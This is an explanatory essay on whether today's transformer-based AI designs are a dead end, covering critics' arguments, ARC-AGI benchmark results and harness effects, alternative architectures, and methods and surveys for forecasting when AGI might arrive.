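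Nearly all leading AI systems are large transformers. Companies first train them to predict text and other data, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at solving problems. The claim that this design is a local optimum combines four separate ones:

- Almost all effort goes into this one design.
- Refining it will stop short of general machine intelligence.
- A better design exists.
- Early versions of the better design do worse than today's models, so a field that follows results won't develop them.

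The field isn't strictly at a local optimum, because small changes still improve the models. Critics worry that the optimum these changes lead to will fall short of general intelligence.

Research effort is concentrated, though this is hard to measure because the leading companies no longer publish full designs. The concentration alone isn't evidence of a mistake, since successful searches narrow too. Ran and colleagues looked for three signs of collapse in language-model searches: a gap to a known solution, narrowing and a long plateau. Of these, the field most clearly shows narrowing.

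The human brain is the closest thing to a known solution. A child learns to speak fluently from perhaps 100 million words, while a large language model trains on more than 100,000 times as many, so the brain's design is better in at least this respect. The dispute is over whether today's model designs will fall short of general intelligence, and whether a search would have to pass through worse designs to reach better ones.

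### What the critics think is missing

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers large language models a dead end. He left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. His main reason is that language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of the system's actions. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026), he says that predicting the next word works well for coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world isn't predictable. He points out that no robot can match an untrained ten-year-old, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours.

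LeCun also compares amounts of data, according to Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A model might train on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or around 100 terabytes. This shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but it is weak evidence of what a mind needs, and his argument about robots is stronger. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of those bytes contain nothing new, and people born blind become just as intelligent.

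The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks generalise unreliably outside the range of their training examples. In June 2025 he cited experiments at Apple with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

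The length of the solutions explains part of that failure. A tower of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish a ten-disk tower without error in about 36% of attempts. Critics of the study also noted that the largest towers needed longer answers than the models could write. A model that can run code can solve a tower of any size with a few lines. But Marcus's broader complaint, that nobody can tell in advance where a model will fail, doesn't depend on this puzzle.

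Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from their own experience. He also said that they have no goal in the world by which to judge whether they are right, and that they can't keep learning while in use. A released model can store notes, but its weights usually stay fixed.

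A network can gradually lose its ability to learn when training continually changes its weights. In 2024 Sutton and colleagues trained an image classifier on one small task after another. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. The network kept its ability to learn when they regularly replaced a few little-used units with random new ones, a method that resembles variation and selection in evolution. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a recent test in which models struggled to improve at a complex board game through repeated attempts, which supports Sutton's complaint.

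### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

Mathematicians have studied a different kind of limit, which comes from a transformer's fixed number of layers. In each layer, the model does a small calculation for every position in the text, using information from other positions. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of these calculations before it produces the next word, however hard the question is.

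Suppose someone numbers five cups, swaps two at a time, and asks where each one ended up. The obvious method is to follow the swaps in order, which takes one step per swap. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0, the class that certain shallow circuits can solve. Most computer scientists believe that no such circuit can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, but nobody has proved it.

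For lists of realistic length, the model could take a shortcut by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, so 100 layers are more than enough if training finds this method. Other tasks seem to have no shortcut. If each step of a computer program depends on the previous one, the only known way to learn its output may be to run it.

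Writing down intermediate steps lifts the limit. If the model writes the positions of the cups after each swap, it can read them on the next pass and only has to work out one more swap. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning can do up to a million rounds in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length (its square or cube, for example), transformers can solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists usually count these as the problems that computers can handle.

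The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Still, it removes the most direct mathematical argument that transformers cannot lead to general intelligence.

Many rival architectures have the same limit on a single pass. State-space models, which carry a compact memory forward through the text, belong to the same class in their common forms. An LSTM can track the cups in one pass because it updates its memory after every word. This also prevents it from processing all the words of a training text at once, as a transformer can, so it trains slowly on modern chips.

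### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argues that intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system learns a new task than by its skill at known ones, because a system can become good at almost any known task with enough practice. In 2019 he designed a test of this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

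Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The rules rely only on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most people find the puzzles easy. Language models improved so slowly on the test that their weakness seemed lasting. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet says that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o.

Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. These scores come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. o3 was one of the first models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chollet called the result surprising and important, and said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked.

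ARC Prize responded with ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules, and in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with games. Scores on each test started low and rose quickly:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 93% (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95% (September 2026, OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

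*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement loop the defining theme of work in 2025. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, receives feedback and tries again, much as code evolution does. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, and ARC Prize keeps another 110 private or shows them only to the models it tests. Each game is a sequence of levels that recombine the same mechanics in harder ways.

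The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit for that level, and later levels count for more. Comparisons with people are therefore easy to misread. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

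Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness kept earlier moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

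The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored. But Opus 5 earned its score on ARC Prize's harder semi-private games, where Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness. Even if OpenAI's settings had tripled that score too, to about 23%, Sol would still have been behind.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

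Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning setting was "none". Good memory seems to have helped Astra more than extra thinking per move. This score would be odd if the adapter helped mainly by preserving reasoning, so much of the gain may come from summarising the history instead of losing part of it.

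Chollet considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not a harness that was built for the test or contains knowledge about it. By his standard, 99.9% is a legitimate result for a system that includes its own memory. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models, and is still eight times Sol's score.

### What each side concludes from the games

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may one day say AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrived with this model. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the result meaningful progress but not AGI. The foundation's reason, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and don't capture the complexity of the real world. The article also notes that Astra did no better than Sol on the combined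 index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and ranked lower on a set of workplace tasks.

The disagreement over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI is partly about definitions. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes, while ARC Prize requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Neither definition refers to architecture. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester considers Astra an early form of AGI, although what it learns lasts only for one session. The AGI Society considers the case unproven, based on much the same evidence.

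The history of the three tests matters more than the label in judging whether today's designs are a dead end. Each test was meant to expose something that existing models lacked, and each time models of broadly the same kind improved enormously within two years of a near-zero score. That record justifies some scepticism about claims to have found the next barrier, although OpenAI hasn't published Astra's architecture, which could include an important change.

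The critics can point to how poorly models score when a new kind of test first appears. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 69% on ARC-AGI-2, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. A model with a general ability to learn new tasks should do well on its first attempt at a new kind of task. Once a test is public, companies can also train on similar material, as OpenAI did when it trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Part of each rapid rise in scores may therefore be skill in Chollet's sense, and the most informative score is the one a model gets on a type of test nobody has prepared it for.

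The game results are also consistent with LeCun's view. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. Those rules are a kind of world model, but the games are small grids that behave the same way every time, and LeCun expects language models to do well in predictable settings.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test usually stops being useful within one to three years, because models reach the top score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch estimates other models' scores from their results on overlapping sets of tests, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if the two share no tests.

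The index rose from about 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the field were nearing a local optimum, the index should be levelling off. Epoch AI finds that the record has instead risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, which is about 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It also finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when companies began to emphasise reasoning and reinforcement learning.

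The index shows no plateau, but a steady rise doesn't show how far current designs can improve. The index also covers only abilities that researchers have built tests for. A model could gain 14 points a year and still be unable to learn a new job over several months, because few tests last that long. The companies have also been spending far more on each generation, so the same steady rise may be getting more expensive.

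### How far the design has already changed

Defenders of today's approach reply that it is still changing. In 2023, GPT-4 mostly answered straight away. Current systems may first write thousands of words of reasoning, run programs to check their work, search for information and keep notes. Reinforcement learning rewards them for getting the right answer rather than for imitating text. Developers added all of this without replacing the transformer.

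Epoch's figures suggest how much this mattered. The best models without reasoning training gained six points a year, while the overall record has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover mostly different periods, with the non-reasoning series running from March 2023 to February 2025. But it fits the view that simply enlarging text predictors was becoming a slow way to improve, and that the field found a better direction.

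It found that direction without much of a drop in performance along the way. The first reasoning model to set a record on the index, o1-mini, scored about four points higher than the best non-reasoning model of the same month. In the landscape picture, this looks like a ridge leading to better performance.

Marcus sees the same change as a vindication. He has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, and in July 2025 he argued that models which write and run code do that. Whether the critics were right depends on what counts as the design. They may have been right that a network that only predicts text would fall short of general intelligence. But their prediction that the field would have to start again somewhere else has done badly so far if the design includes the transformer and everything built around it. These changes address Sutton's objection least, because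 notes and summaries help a model remember what happened without changing its weights.

### Rival designs

Some alternatives do well for their size. In *Less is More*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau describes a network with only seven million weights. It produces a first solution to a puzzle, then applies the same two layers repeatedly to improve it. This allows many rounds of calculation without writing out intermediate steps. The network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several large language models of the time. But it had to be trained on ARC puzzles, and it can't do anything else.

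Another winner, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, starts with an untrained network and trains it only on the puzzle it has to solve. It looks for the shortest description of the example grids, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, which is far below current models' scores but impressive for a system trained on no other puzzles.

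The second prize went to Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer for a system that uses evolution. A language model proposes programs to solve a puzzle, refines the better ones, and is then trained on the results of its own search. Failed programs can also be used as training data, because a program that produces the wrong grids is still a correct solution to a different puzzle whose answers are those grids. The system solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test. The model it trains is a transformer, so the system is an alternative to relying on a fixed model, but not to the transformer itself.

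LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns from video by predicting a short numerical summary of what is hidden or comes next, rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun still worked there, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is a good result for so little robot data, though far from what a ten-year-old can do. V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers, so LeCun objects mainly to what models learn to predict rather than to their layers.

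The alternatives closest to everyday use are hybrids. A standard transformer compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. State-space layers avoid this by carrying forward a memory of fixed size. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, combines the two kinds of layer. It scores 143 on Epoch's index, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and 19 points below the record. Nvidia may have spent much less on training than the leaders did, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the design.

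None of these systems performs nearly as well as the best transformers across a wide range of tasks. We would expect this whether their designs are worse, or better but still at an early stage.

### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, gave a reason why a better design might stay at that early stage. She argued that research ideas often win because they suit the chips and software of their time, not because they are the best. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had worked out its central methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the day ran them badly. These methods became practical only when people began to train networks on graphics chips developed for video games.

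Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. Suppose a new design needs only half as many operations to learn the same thing, but its irregular calculations use 5% of the chip's capacity, compared with 40% for a transformer, so training it takes four times as long. A laboratory comparing the two on its existing machines will choose the transformer. Nobody will then write faster software or build chips for the new design, so it will stay slow, and the transformer will remain a local optimum because of the equipment, even though the new design needs fewer operations.

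Hooker explains how a field could get stuck, but her argument doesn't show that a better design exists. Her view has become more definite. In 2025 she argued that making models larger brings diminishing returns, and she co-founded Adaption Labs, which aims to build systems that keep learning from experience.

The recent move from LSTMs to transformers is a poor example of such a valley, because the transformer suited GPUs better and was already ahead in small experiments. Some designs that suit GPUs less well have made up part of the disadvantage with custom GPU code, as Mamba, a state-space model, did in 2023. That code might become cheaper to write as language models get better at writing it. New chips cost much more, and few companies would pay for them before a design had worked well on existing ones.

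## Forecasting breakthroughs in machine intelligence

If general intelligence needs a new idea, a forecaster has to estimate, without knowing what the idea is, when somebody will find it. People have tried counting years of failure, counting past discoveries, studying sudden jumps in other technologies, extending trends and asking experts. Their dates for AGI range from 2027 to after 3000, partly because their definitions of AGI vary.

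### Base rates without a single success

The mathematician Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is how often it has risen before. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the share of successes. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone about 70 years without producing AGI. With the two imaginary years added, the rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year.

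The rule generalises to any starting chance. If the chance of success in the very first year was 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next one is 1/(N + n). The chance of another m failures in a row is a product of fractions in which nearly everything cancels, so the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 10/81, or 12.3%, for the next ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that N = 2 is absurdly optimistic, since in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI by 1966. He prefers a first-year chance of 1/300, which gives a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years, and he considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. One of his reasons is a list of 11 great scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He calls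 all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

Counting calendar years ignores how much work goes into each one, so Davidson's alternative counts every 1% increase in the total AI research ever done as one attempt. In American research as a whole, the number of researchers grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. If total research grows at that rate, a year contains about 4.2 attempts. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, which gives 10.5 attempts a year. A year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, so the 70 years become 175 and the next ten become 25.

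| First-year chance | Chance of AGI in ten years, counting years | Counting research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The change makes almost no difference at 1/2, because the extra past failures cancel out the extra future attempts, but it nearly doubles the estimate at 1/300. Davidson found a similar increase for 2021 to 2036, from 4.2% to 7.9%. Counting growth in the computation used for the largest training run raised his estimate to about 15%. His cautious scenario for that version allowed for a run of about 6.5×10^26 operations by 2036, and a run in 2025 had already nearly reached that.

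At N = 300, seventy years of failure is only weak evidence against AGI, lowering the chance for the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must have some other reason.

The method's weakness is that it uses no information about how close the field is to AGI. It would give the same 2.6% if computers still couldn't play chess. It also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and a reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that it isn't clear what a "first trial" would be. Davidson replies that models in which AGI requires several steps in order give similar answers after a few decades. But they do so because they treat the number of remaining steps as unknown. If the field has settled on a design that can't lead to AGI, the method would still wrongly count each year spent refining it as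 another chance of success.

### Counting the insights still to come

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to measure progress in ideas. It listed the major insights in the history of AI with their dates, and found that since 1945 they had arrived at a roughly steady rate. Epoch AI explains that an insight had to be at least as significant as the LSTM to count. The user then guesses what fraction f of the necessary insights people already have, and the model extends the line. If the rate stays constant,

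years left = years so far × (1 − f) / f

From 1945 to 2026 is 81 years. If we have found 90% of the insights in that time, finding the rest at the same rate will take nine more years. If we have found 50%, it will take another 81 years, and if we have found 10%, another 729.

The number of insights on the list doesn't appear in this formula. The list is evidence of a steady rate, but the forecast depends almost entirely on the guess about f. A Pareto distribution can replace that guess, so that the chance that AGI needs more than x insights falls as a power of x. In the simplest case, if n insights have not been enough, the chance that m more will be is m/(n + m), which is the base-rate formula with N = 1. The Median Group's distribution has a longer tail, and Epoch AI reads the group's results as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. In 2023, Epoch's staff divided their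 trust among five such models and gave this one 3%.

The rate may fall if the easiest insights are already gone, or rise if more researchers find the remaining ones faster. A bigger problem is that some insights matter much more than others. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, yet a list like this counts it as one insight.

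### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that had suddenly jumped ahead of their past trend. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the aircraft speed record had been rising by 10 km/h a year and a new plane beat it by 500 km/h a year later, that would be 50 years of progress in one year, a jump of 49 years.

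AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten events that clearly advanced a technology by more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. According to Discover, the first nuclear weapons matched about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives.

These counts don't show how common large jumps are, because AI Impacts (2019) went looking for them and acknowledges that its cases are probably heavily skewed toward them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about four technologies in 50 have had a large, robust jump, and suggests that even this may be too high. If each of the 50 had a 100-year history, that would be one jump per 1,250 years of a technology's life, or a 0.8% chance in any ten years.

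Some people expect AI to be an exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which a single insight turns pattern matchers into true intelligence, and AI jumps almost at once from far below human level to human level or beyond. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds the arguments for such an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so.

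But a breakthrough doesn't have to produce a sudden jump. When reasoning models first appeared, their lead on Epoch's index was worth only about eight months of earlier progress. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a discontinuity, yet progress has been much faster since. The low base rate of discontinuities is evidence against AGI arriving overnight, but it is much weaker evidence against someone finding the idea that eventually leads to AGI.

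### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasts based on trends use the information about recent progress that base rates leave out. The best-known trend comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent that completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones has a horizon of about two hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

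The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and possibly every four months in 2024. If it was 16 hours in spring 2026, a working year of about 2,000 hours was seven doublings away. Agents would reach it in mid-2030 at seven months per doubling, or in the second half of 2028 at four.

METR can no longer check whether the trend is continuing. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved the measurements to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time either has to be estimated from a few of the longest tasks or exceeds them all. In early September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*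 still included no model newer than Mythos Preview.

The tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are based on how long the tasks take somebody new to the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. If horizons double every seven months, agents would be almost four years behind in a field where their horizon is a hundred times shorter.

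An exponential fits METR's early data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. The data therefore can't be used to predict a plateau. They also reflect every idea that researchers had while METR was measuring, including reasoning models. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that ideas of similar value will keep arriving at the same rate. That may well be right for a few years, but it is exactly what people who call today's designs a local optimum dispute.

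### From a trend to a date

A trend can be used to date AGI only if we know what level counts as AGI. Early forecasters used the computing power of the brain as that level. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which includes the estimate for rerunning evolution, had a median of about 2050, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040.

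The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts the arrival of something narrower, an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They have added forecasting methods based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

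The simple version of the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If it doubles every six months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 33, Kokotajlo's median of 2 for present uplift means that uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 32, which takes two and a half years. With his rough lower bound of 1.04, it has to grow from 0.04 to 32, which takes nearly five years. This method at least measures the quantity it forecasts, but researchers disagree about the present value. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not always do so, since both had pauses in 2026.

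### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Experts can in principle weigh all of this evidence together, but small changes in the question can shift their answers by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For machines able to take over every occupation, the median was 2116. A year earlier, a survey that only 17% of invited researchers answered had produced a median of 2059 for the first question.

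The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

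The tests for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, include assembling a complicated model car from instructions, so the forecast depends partly on robotics. A question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests, including learning to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
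| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the definition above | 2050, if this century |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| AI Futures model | December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| Kokotajlo's own forecast | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 2028 |

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, predicts "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction.

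### How well the forecasts have done

No forecast of AGI has come true yet, so forecasters can be judged only on shorter-term predictions and on how their AGI dates have moved. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in this conclusion, though he also says his own forecasts were too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is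 substantially underestimating progress.

Experts in an older survey predicted some narrow milestones reasonably well. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, for example, they expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by about mid-2020, and it did so in 2021. But they also expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, which Asterisk judged had not happened. Asterisk admits that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective.

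Forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later as benchmark scores rose. Metaculus's median was 2039 in October 2022, about 2031 by early 2025, and October 2032 in July 2026, which still put AGI about six years away. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* judged progress to have run at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected, and moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. Their December model had already put full coding automation three to five years later than before. AI Futures Project says that most of that shift came from improving the model and less of it from new evidence. Because these forecasts can move by years without much changing in the world, they should carry a wide margin of error.

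Forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be too optimistic about AGI. Over 18 months, most progress comes from ideas that people already have, and forecasters who expected those ideas to keep working did well. Their record is little evidence of how well they would predict an idea that nobody has had.

### Forecasting an idea nobody has had

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we can't predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a future theory in detail would already have it. This rules out forecasting what a breakthrough will be, but not when it will come. Insurers can forecast how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, but they rely on records of thousands of past fires, and there are no past cases of AGI to base a forecast on.

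Breakthroughs are easier to forecast once part of the idea exists. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within weeks Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, though he didn't know of an element that would sustain one. German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and in 1939 several laboratories found that each split released extra neutrons, which was what Szilard needed. The bomb of 1945 advanced explosives by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress, but physicists could foresee it six years ahead. Szilard could forecast it even earlier because he had already worked out half of the invention.

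AI researchers can name some missing abilities, as Szilard could name the property he needed. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning and learning from video, which Sutton and LeCun also see as gaps. But these are descriptions of problems, and researchers may be wrong about which ones matter. Even people who know the technology well can miss a turning point. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, recalls thinking the excitement over ChatGPT was overdone, because ChatGPT looked like an extension of methods he already knew. Researchers first introduced the transformer as a better way to translate.

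An early sign is useful only if it is much more likely when a breakthrough is near than when it isn't. If the chance of a breakthrough in the next ten years is 5%, a sign that is ten times as likely when one is coming as when one isn't raises that chance to about 34%. Another record on a familiar benchmark would barely change the estimate, because refining existing methods produces such records anyway.

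A model that got better at a job over several months by changing its own weights, without losing older skills, would be a much stronger sign of a breakthrough. So would a high score on the first attempt at a new kind of test, before any company had trained for it. The earliest sign might be a small network that does no better than a transformer of the same size but gains on it as both get larger. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM was visible in models small enough for many university laboratories to train.
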